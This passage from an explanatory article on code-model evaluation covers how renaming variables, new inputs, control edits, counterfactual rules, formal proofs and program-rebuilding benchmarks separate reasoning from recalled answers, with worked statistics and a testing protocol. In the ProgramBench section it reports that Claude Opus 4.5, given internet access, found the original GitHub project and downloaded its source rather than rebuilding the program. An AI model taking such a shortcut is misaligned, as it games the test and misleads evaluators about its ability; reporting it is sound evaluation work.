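invariance failure = *L* / *B* = 12 / 80 = 15%.

Comparing benchmark scores before and after renaming shows only the net change. Here, the net change suggests that renaming hardly matters, although 22 of the 100 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong answers, shows whether the 12 losses and 10 gains are lopsided enough to rule out chance. It ignores the 78 programs whose result stayed the same, because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, they carry no information about a difference. If renaming were as likely to help as to hurt, each of the 22 changes would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 10 would then occur 83% of the time, so the 2-point fall is no evidence of harm. A common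 approximation gives the same result:

χ² = (|*L* − *G*| − 1)² / (*L* + *G*) = 1/22 ≈ 0.05,

far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. With 22 changes, the split would have to be at least 17 to 5.

The test detects only a net change in the number of correct answers, so it can miss sensitivity to names. If renaming fixed 50 answers and broke 50 others, the test would show no effect.

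Two nearly equal falls can also differ in statistical significance. Spiess and colleagues applied McNemar's test to each of their 14 models. Llama 3.1 8B lost 3.25 points and GPT-5 Nano lost 3.32, but Llama's fall was significant only at the 5% level, while GPT-5 Nano's was significant at the 0.1% level. GPT-5 Nano had got only about 3% of the original programs wrong, so few of its answers could change from wrong to right, and most of its changes were losses. Llama must have had more answers change in both directions.

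### Answers that change without any renaming

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Commercial services can give varying answers even at temperature 0, which removes this randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of its additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

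A model's code can vary between runs and still be correct. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced 6 to 11 different versions of its code per experiment at temperature 0, and every version was correct. Individual results can also vary while the average stays steady. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on 43 requirements. The model's success rate was close to 96% each time, but it produced the same number of valid tests in all three runs for only 33 of the requirements.

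Invariance failure therefore needs a baseline, which researchers can get by running the original programs twice. Suppose that 9 of the 80 right answers in the invented example are wrong on the second run. The model then fails on 11.25% of them without any renaming, and the new names account for only the remaining 3.75 percentage points, or about 3 of the 12 lost answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar check by comparing two samples from the same model, where no real effect exists.

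To see why subtraction works, let *pᵢ* be the chance that the model gets program *i* right with the original names, and *qᵢ* the chance with new ones. If the runs are independent, the expected number of lost answers is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*) after renaming and the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) after a plain repeat. The difference is

sum over programs of *pᵢ*(*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*),

which is zero if renaming changes no program's chance of a right answer. It can also be close to zero if renaming makes some programs harder and others easier. Running both versions several times avoids this problem, because it gives an estimate of *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* for each program.

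This subtraction isn't needed for the net change in score, because a repeat run gains as many correct answers as it loses on average. Repeat runs show only how much the score varies by chance.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness from a model's answers, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model answers a true-or-false question with a single token, and renaming lowers its chance of being right from 51% to 49%. At temperature 0, its score on that question would fall from 100% to 0%.

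### What 37 programs can show

Even a perfectly repeatable model would score differently on another set of programs. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. If each program counts as one pass or fail, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* the number of programs. GPT-4o scored 76.6% on the 37 ClassEval programs that Le and colleagues used, so

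standard error = √(0.766 × 0.234 / 37) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points.

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, runs from about 63% to 90%. If the original and renamed scores came from unrelated sets of 37 programs, a fall would have to reach about 20 points to be significant. Most of the falls on ClassEval were under 10 points.

Even these margins may be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that the usual error bars tend to be much too small for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets all 37 programs right, even though a model that fails 8% of similar programs would get a perfect score about 5% of the time.

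Running each program five times doesn't solve the problem. It produces 185 answers, and treating them as 185 programs would shrink the standard error to about 3 points. But if a model always fails a certain program, five runs record the same failure five times. The variance of a score (the square of its standard error) has two parts:

variance = (variation between programs + variation within a program / *K*) / *n*.

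Increasing the number of programs, *n*, reduces both parts of the variance, but increasing the number of runs, *K*, reduces only the second. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, more runs can remove at most two thirds of the variance. Removing that much would reduce the 7 points to about 4.

Several questions about the same program have a similar limitation. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it with mathematics problems made from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates.

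Pairing helps more, because a program that is hard with its original names is usually hard with new ones too, and comparing each program with its own renamed version cancels out this shared difficulty. In the invented example, the standard error of the net change is 4.7 points with pairing and 5.8 without. The advantage would be larger if fewer answers had changed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates the gain for comparisons between typical models on HumanEval's 164 problems. Without pairing or averaging over repeated runs, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 points. Either method alone reduces this to 8, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

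Even a paired test can't detect small falls in a very small sample. With 37 programs scored once each, the smallest significant fall under McNemar's exact test is six answers lost and none gained, or 16 points. Le and colleagues averaged several runs, which allows finer comparisons, but their table of scores has no error bars or counts of lost and gained answers, so readers can't apply a paired test to it.

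### Renaming compared with extra parentheses

Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary when the code stays the same. To tell whether renaming lowers the score more than other edits do, researchers also need a control, an edit that changes neither the names nor the program's behaviour.

Aditi (September 2026) reports an experiment with two such controls in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*. SystemVerilog is a language for describing and checking computer hardware, and an assertion is a formal statement of something that must be true of a design. The models read short pieces of code with nested conditions and had to write assertions stating exactly when each assignment happens. For example, if the code sets `x` to `y` when `a` is true, and otherwise sets `x` to `z` when `b` is true, the condition for the second assignment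 is "`b` and not `a`".

Aditi tested two small models on 295 assignments from 40 programs. One edit replaced the names with neutral ones such as `id_000`. The controls either reversed the order of conditions, turning `a && b && c` into `c && b && a`, or added redundant parentheses. Reordering applied to only 280 of the assignments. An automatic check restored the original names in the models' answers and tested whether each condition was logically equivalent to the correct one. The table gives net changes in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

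| Model | Edit | Net change | Lost | Gained | Invariance failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | New names | −1.0 (−7.3 to 5.2) | 21 | 18 | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | New order | −2.9 (−10.4 to 2.9) | 19 | 11 | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Extra parentheses | −11.2 (−21.3 to −2.2) | 45 | 12 | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | New names | +9.8 (−2.5 to 21.6) | 31 | 60 | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | New order | +5.0 (−5.2 to 15.6) | 24 | 38 | 16.1% |
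| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Extra parentheses | −4.1 (−13.7 to 6.1) | 43 | 31 | 27.0% |

DeepSeek-Coder's score rose by almost ten points after renaming, yet nearly a fifth of its right answers became wrong. That loss alone doesn't prove that the model depended on familiar names. In both models, the control that added parentheses spoiled more right answers than renaming did, and the one that reordered code spoiled almost as many. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from a general sensitivity to how code is written.

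Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the fall in score. Aditi ran both models at temperature 0 on a single computer, so a busy server could not have affected the answers. Aditi also checked 30 of the lost answers by hand and found no grading errors. In 28, the model got the logic wrong, and in the other two it merged several assertions into one, against the instructions.

The comparison between edits is less certain, because the intervals for invariance failure overlap and the result depends on the measure. Counting gains as well as losses, renaming changed the result for 30.8% of DeepSeek-Coder's answers, and parentheses changed it for 25.1%. Parentheses may also be an unusually disruptive control in a task centered on logical conditions. Several controls that alter about as much text as renaming would make the comparison fairer. Rewording the prompt could also serve as a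 control, since a longer prompt lowered GPT-5.2's score about as much as new names did.

The 295 assignments came from only 40 programs, and those in the same program are not independent, because they share conditions and the model answers them together. Aditi therefore calculated intervals by redrawing whole programs at random 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time. DeepSeek-Coder had 31 losses and 60 gains, but its interval includes zero, so even a rise of 9.8 points could be chance. McNemar's test would make the same rise look decisive, with a probability of about 0.3%, because it treats every assignment as independent.

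The grader also needs checking, because it can cause some of the fall. Bisharat and colleagues first graded TLA+ specifications with files that look up certain names, many of which don't appear in the task descriptions. A model can sometimes guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK`, but not the random string that replaces it. On the 90 tasks that they could also grade by behaviour, most of the apparent effect of renaming came from the grader. Renaming lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 10.4 points with the name-based grader and 3.1 points with the behaviour-based one. For GPT-5, the falls were 2.4 points and zero.

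### Ceilings, floors and rankings

GPT-5's result also illustrates a floor effect. It solved only 10.9% of those tasks with either set of names, so its score had little room to fall. Bisharat and colleagues tested whether any change in score was smaller than 5 points and found that it was, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to 2.9 points. But a loss of 5 points would have been almost half of GPT-5's score, so this is weak evidence that names don't affect its performance.

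When a model scores near the maximum, a small fall in score can mean a large proportional rise in errors. In Spiess and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Pro lost 0.9 points after renaming, but its error rate more than doubled. On 800 programs, that is about 6 errors before renaming and 13 after, a difference that could be due to chance. Such cases are easier to interpret when the original score, the net change and the invariance failure are reported together.

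When the original programs are too easy, scores near the maximum can also hide differences between models. In Le and colleagues' test, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3 both scored 99.3% on LiveCodeBench with the original names, but 89.7% and 98.6% respectively with medical names.

Even when renaming lowers every score, one model overtakes another only if the leading model's score falls further, by more than its original lead. On LiveCodeBench, all four models lost points under all four kinds of renaming, but none overtook a model that had originally scored higher. On ClassEval, look-alike names moved DeepSeek V3 from second place to last. But only 5.4 points separated the bottom three models, which is less than the standard error of a single score on 37 programs.

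## Which tests can separate reasoning from recall?

No single test can separate reasoning from recall, because each one rules out some shortcuts but not others. The best test for recall triggered by names changes the names and the inputs separately, to see whether familiar names help mainly on the published inputs. Showing that a model follows the code also requires a test that changes what a program does but keeps its names.

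### Crossing names with inputs

A model may score lower after renaming because it has lost a cue to a remembered answer, or because the new names make the code harder to follow. Testing it on new inputs helps to separate these explanations. A remembered output is normally right only for the published input, so if recall was raising the score, renaming should lower it much less on new inputs than on published ones. If the unfamiliar names make the code harder to follow, the drop should be about the same on both.

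An evaluator can check this by testing every program in four versions. The scores below are invented, in percent.

| | Old names, old inputs | Old names, new inputs | New names, old inputs | New names, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Model B | 90 | 90 | 80 | 80 |

On the old inputs alone, the models look identical, since both fall from 90 to 80 after renaming. The difference appears when the evaluator calculates

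extra cost = cost of renaming on old inputs − cost of renaming on new inputs.

Renaming lowers Model A's score by 10 points on old inputs (from 90 to 80) but by only 1 point on new ones (from 80 to 79). The 9-point difference suggests recall that depends on the original names. Model B's score drops by 10 points (from 90 to 80) on both, which suggests that unfamiliar names lower its performance in general.

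The subtraction cancels any difference in difficulty between old and new inputs, as long as that difference is the same under both sets of names. This fails when scores are near the top or bottom of the scale. If the new inputs are so hard that a model fails on nearly all of them, renaming can't lower the score much further, and the result will look like recall. New inputs should therefore resemble the old ones in type and size. It also helps to check whether wrong answers on new inputs repeat the published outputs, as Le and colleagues did.

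The design detects only recall that depends on names. Suppose a model scored 90 on the original inputs and 80 on new ones, whether or not the names were changed. Its extra loss from renaming would be zero, but it might still be recognising programs by their structure and recalling their outputs. The new inputs might also be harder, which would explain the 10-point drop without recall.

The design also needs a fairly large benchmark. If Model A's four scores came from independent samples, each sample would need about 270 programs for the 9-point difference to be statistically significant. Using the same programs in all four versions usually reduces the number needed.

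Two published experiments come close to this design. Spiess and colleagues tested new names and new inputs separately, but not together. Le and colleagues tried new inputs under both old and new names, but their table lists only the number of remembered outputs, not accuracy on the new inputs.

### ClassEval-Obf and the problem with fixed names

Le and colleagues recommend that benchmarks combine new inputs with renaming. Their own benchmark, ClassEval-Obf, seems to use only renaming, since they describe it as ClassEval with the four kinds of new name. They report that most differences between the original and renamed scores are between 3% and 7%, and they take these small differences as a sign that the new benchmark measures reasoning more reliably.

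A small difference in scores can't show that ClassEval rewarded recall triggered by familiar names and that the new names removed the reward, because scores would then have fallen a lot. When scores barely change, the simplest explanation is that the original and renamed benchmarks measure nearly the same thing. In the extreme case, every model fails under every set of names, so the scores don't differ at all and the benchmark measures nothing.

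The 3% to 7% range also fits the averages better than the individual results. In the main experiment on the same 37 classes, the four models' average drops ranged from about 2 to 7 points, but only 6 of the 16 individual drops were between 3 and 7. There was probably little recall to remove, since the test for remembered outputs on ClassEval with its original names found at most two each for GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

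Better evidence would come from programs that no model had seen. If ClassEval-Obf scores predicted performance on those programs more accurately than ClassEval scores did, the renamed version would be the better measure of reasoning.

Models can also memorise a fixed set of renamed programs. ClassEval-Obf renames deterministically, so a published class always has the same new names, and a later model could train on them. Something like this probably happened with the renamed pandas problems, which CodeLlama solved without any documentation.

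An evaluator can generate new names at random for each test so that models can't rely on remembered ones. Some sets of names will be harder than others, so it is best to use several and give every model the same sets. If the evaluator publishes the generator and, after the test, its random seed, others can recreate the names. The generator should avoid look-alike names, which add a separate difficulty. A model may still recognize a program by its structure and recall the correct outputs, which renaming doesn't change, so the evaluator needs new inputs too.

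### Changing what the program does

Even the crossed design can miss a shortcut. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a Java program with a method called `binomialCoefficient`. Asked for the program's output, a language model used the well-known formula for counting combinations instead of stepping through the code. The formula works for any input, so removing the name could lower accuracy as much on new inputs as on old ones. If a model often did this, its results would look like Model B's, even though it wasn't struggling with unfamiliar names.

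To catch this shortcut, the evaluator has to change the program so that its behavior no longer matches its name. In `count_long_words` from the first section, for example, changing `>=` to `>` lowers the correct answer for the words "tea", "coffee" and "water" from 2 to 1. The table shows what a model would answer if it used each method perfectly.

| Method | Original | New names | `>=` changed to `>` |
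|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the code | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Recall the output from the names | 2 | No cue | 2 |
| Recall the output from the structure | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Work out what the names promise | 2 | No cue | 2 |

Renaming alone can't distinguish a model that traces the code from one that recognises its structure, because both answer 2. The edit exposes every shortcut in the table, but renaming is still necessary because a model might trace code well only when the names are helpful, and it would still pass the edited version. A strict score would therefore count a program as understood only if the model answers correctly for the original, renamed and edited versions.

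Evaluators can also keep the program and change the rules it runs under. For example, a prompt might say that list positions start at 1 instead of Python's usual 0, so position 2 of the word list holds "coffee" and not "water". Researchers call such variants counterfactual tasks. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) found that language models did much worse on counterfactual tasks than on the ordinary versions, but mostly better than chance. The researchers also checked whether the models had understood the changed rule. GPT-4 usually had but still lost accuracy, so misunderstanding the instructions doesn't explain its losses.

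A lower score on a counterfactual task doesn't prove recall, because models have had less practice with the unfamiliar rule. The wrong answers are more informative than the score. A model that keeps answering "water" is applying the ordinary rule, whereas scattered mistakes suggest that it is applying the new one with errors. The operator-swapping experiment showed that some newer models can follow changed rules almost perfectly on short programs.

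In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) combined changed rules with edited programs. They gave open coding models a program in simplified C and the language's formal rules, and asked whether the program would run or stop with an error. Each valid program had five faulty versions, one for each kind of error. One program calculates a whole-number square root, and a faulty version sets `n` to 0 inside the loop and then divides by `n`. Both use the same names, so a model that only recognises the square-root calculation will give both the same verdict and get one wrong.

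The models did especially badly when operators had swapped meanings or unfamiliar symbols. But a model can sometimes reach the right verdict without tracing the program. For example, it can spot a `break` statement outside a loop, another of the five errors, from the program's layout.

In *Memorize or Generalize?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) test whether a model still writes correct code after the meaning of a task changes. A model that writes the old solution to the new task has relied on recall where it needed to reason. They criticise tests that treat any resemblance to known code as harmful memorisation, since reusing a standard solution is often sensible.

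### New problems, private code and intermediate steps

Other tests are meant to make recall impossible by using material the model hasn't seen or asking for answers that nobody has published. The table shows what each can and can't prevent.

| Test | Shortcut it blocks | Shortcut it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Problems newer than the training data | Recalling the problem and its solution | Recalling an older problem that is nearly the same |
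| Private code | Recalling that codebase | Guessing from descriptive names |
| An unfamiliar programming language | Copying remembered code word for word | Translating remembered code |
| Questions about intermediate states | Recalling only the final output | Recognising a standard algorithm and its usual steps |
| Rebuilding a program without its source code | Reading the original names | Recognising the program and recalling its source |

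SWE-rebench, a leaderboard for repository tasks, reports results by month, so models can be tested on problems they can't have trained on. One month's problems may be harder than another's, so a drop in a single model's score is weak evidence of recall. Better evidence is a model beating its rivals on problems from before its training ended but losing to them on later ones.

Private code doesn't go out of date in the same way, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks, and testing a commercial model means sending the code to another company. Private sets also tend to be small. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs, keeps only 3 of its 25 programs private. A complete failure on those three would be informative, but three programs are too few to show whether recall adds a few points to the overall score.

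Evaluators can ask about a program's state partway through its run. For `count_long_words`, they could ask for the value of `total` after the loop has processed "coffee". The answer is 1, so a model that has memorised only the final output, 2, will get it wrong. Choosing the points at random makes it less likely that a model has memorised the answers.

Thimmaiah and colleagues asked models to write out every step of a program's execution. They also replaced descriptive variable names in the human-written programs with random strings, to remove clues about what the programs were for. Only a handful of the 11 models produced any completely correct traces, and the best reached 35%.

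A model that scores low on full traces can't carry out a long calculation without error, but it may still understand each step. Marinov and colleagues asked a simpler question, whether a program will run, partly to separate errors in long calculations from failures to understand the steps. The models they tested still often failed to follow the supplied rules, so the length of the traces is not the only difficulty.

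### Rebuilding a program without reading it

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave agents no source code. They compiled 200 open-source programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the SQLite database and the video tool FFmpeg. An agent receives a compiled program and its user documentation. It can run the program but not read or decompile it. It must write a program that behaves the same way, in any programming language and without internet access. Hidden tests, with a median of 770 per task, compare the two programs' behaviour.

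This design avoids the unfair tests in SWE-bench. The hidden tests check only what the program does, so the agent never has to guess the name of an internal function such as `get_annotation`. If the agent is unsure what the program should do, it can run the original to find out.

The agent may still identify the program, because the documentation and help text describe what it does. In an early trial with internet access, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the GitHub project a program came from and downloaded the source code. Blocking internet access prevents the download, but a model that can identify a project may also recall parts of its code.

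Such a memory would be especially useful if the hidden tests covered undocumented commands, since an agent that remembered the source would know to try them. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no such tests. They may have missed some, because the tests for seqtk, a tool for genetic sequences, reportedly use two subcommands that the agent's documentation doesn't mention.

Yang and colleagues tested for recall by making models use a different programming language from the original. If the models had been copying remembered code, their scores should have fallen. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the others hardly changed. The switch also increased the share of runs that used Python from 36% to 51%, and some models may have benefited because they write better Python. The change of language therefore affected more than recall, and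 a model could still have translated code it remembered.

None of the nine models tested in May 2026 fully solved a task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are out of date as a measure of ability, but they show that whatever those models remembered was not enough to reproduce the programs.

Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and the models used far fewer files. The models were evidently not copying whole projects, but they could still have remembered the logic and written it more concisely.

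Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results but may have contributed. That seems right, but the failures are weak evidence because well-known programs may be both easier to remember and harder to rebuild.

A better way to measure the value of names is to give the same task with and without them. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) does this for computer chips, which agents must rebuild by sending signals to a circuit's pins and observing the response. The average score was 24.6% when the pins had anonymous labels and 30.9% when agents were told what the circuit was for and what each pin did.

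The gain of 6.3 points might not come from recall, since knowing that a pin resets the circuit also helps an agent plan its experiments. Adding newly designed circuits to the benchmark could help separate these two explanations. If the descriptions helped much more with well-known designs than with new ones of similar difficulty, recall would be a likely reason.

### Renaming in formal proofs

Mathematical proofs allow a similar test, because a computer can check every step. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) used the Natural Number Game, in which players prove basic facts about whole numbers in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Players start from a few axioms and can otherwise use only what they have already proved.

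Li replaced names such as `add` and `succ` (the next number) with increasingly random strings. The probability of replacing each character was

*P* = λ^2.5,

where the noise level λ took six values from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.4, about one character in ten changed, and at λ = 1, all of them did. The procedure also inserted and deleted some characters. Five models attempted all 68 theorems five times at each level.

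GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved significantly fewer theorems with the altered names. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which all reason before answering, showed no significant change. Reasoning models were also steadier on output prediction. But the lack of a significant change doesn't prove that their accuracy stayed the same. GPT-5's p-value was 0.086, close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and the test may have been too small to detect a modest drop.

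All five models took longer with the altered names. Li suggests that they had to search harder or reconstruct the logic. But random strings usually break into more tokens, and writing those extra tokens could explain part of the delay. Counting the steps in each model's reasoning would be more informative than timing the response.

The altered names prevent a model from copying a remembered proof word for word, but the structure of whole-number arithmetic stays the same. Li notes that a model might recognise that structure, although none of the models mentioned doing so. The experiment also has no theorems from outside the game, which would be the equivalent of new inputs. Adding some, under both the original and the altered names, would show whether familiar names help mainly with the published theorems.

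### Proofs that programs are correct

Most code benchmarks judge a program by running it on a limited number of inputs. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, propose that models should also prove that their programs meet a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, the chance that it passes 1,000 random tests is

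(1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.905, or about 90%.

A proof covers every input that the specification allows, so it can expose a bug that a model remembered along with a common solution. For nearly a decade, Java's standard binary search calculated the midpoint of a list as `(lo + hi) / 2`, which fails when the sum is too large for an integer variable. A model that reproduced this code would pass any test with lists of ordinary size, but it couldn't prove the code correct under a specification that included the integer limit.

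A proof that a program is correct doesn't show how the model found the program. A remembered sorting function is still correct, and a model may remember its proof as well. Proofs fix the problem of weak tests, but an evaluator who wants to rule out recall still needs new specifications or new names.

Proving correctness was also much harder for models than passing tests. Amrollahi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 to write functions in Lean and gave them up to 50 attempts to prove each one correct. On Verina, a benchmark of 189 tasks, Claude succeeded on 15% and GPT-5.1 on 19%. On VeriBench, which has 153 tasks, each model succeeded on one. For many other functions that passed the tests, including 60% of Claude's on Verina, the model could not prove the function either correct or incorrect. A benchmark that counted every missing proof as an error would therefore fail many programs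 that might be correct.

This should become less of an obstacle as models get better at writing proofs. An evaluator could also ask for a narrower guarantee than full correctness, for example that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such a proof would still cover far more inputs than ordinary tests could. A model may have seen public code in training, but it is less likely to have seen a proof about that code.

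### A short protocol

An evaluator who wants to test a model on output prediction could proceed as follows:

1. Choose several hundred programs from the benchmark, along with some private or very recent ones of similar difficulty.
2. Generate several sets of new names for each program, and run the renamed versions to confirm that they behave like the original.
3. Create new inputs that resemble the published ones but produce different outputs.
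4. Make a small edit to each program that changes its output and keeps its names.
5. Make a harmless edit as well, such as adding parentheses, to see how much any change in the text affects the model.
6. Test all four combinations of names and inputs, as well as the edited programs, several times each. Keep the prompt and reasoning settings fixed, and shuffle the order.
7. Compare the results program by program, and count the wrong answers that repeat a published output.

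The table shows what the evaluator could conclude from each result.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Renaming costs more on old inputs than on new ones, and wrong answers often repeat published outputs | Familiar names help the model recall published answers |
| Renaming costs about the same on old and new inputs | The model depends on names, because the new ones are harder to process or the old ones suggest what the program does |
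| New inputs lower the score equally under both sets of names | The model recalls outputs through other cues, or the new inputs are harder |
| The model does well with new names and inputs, but gives the old answer after the behaviour changes | The model recognises familiar programs and overlooks the change |
| The model does well in every version, including the edited programs | Its answers follow what the code does, at least for programs of this kind and length |
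| Renaming changes the answers no more than a repeat run or the harmless edit does | The test found no effect specific to names, though it may have missed a small one |

If a model scores lower on a benchmark's programs when their inputs are changed, it may have been recalling the original answers, or the new inputs may be harder. Testing an equivalent change on private or recent programs that the model hasn't seen helps separate these explanations. If the score on those programs doesn't fall, recall is the more likely explanation.

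Only the first result supports the claim that a benchmark rewards recall triggered by familiar names, and only if the extra drop in performance appears on the benchmark's own programs and is large enough to matter.
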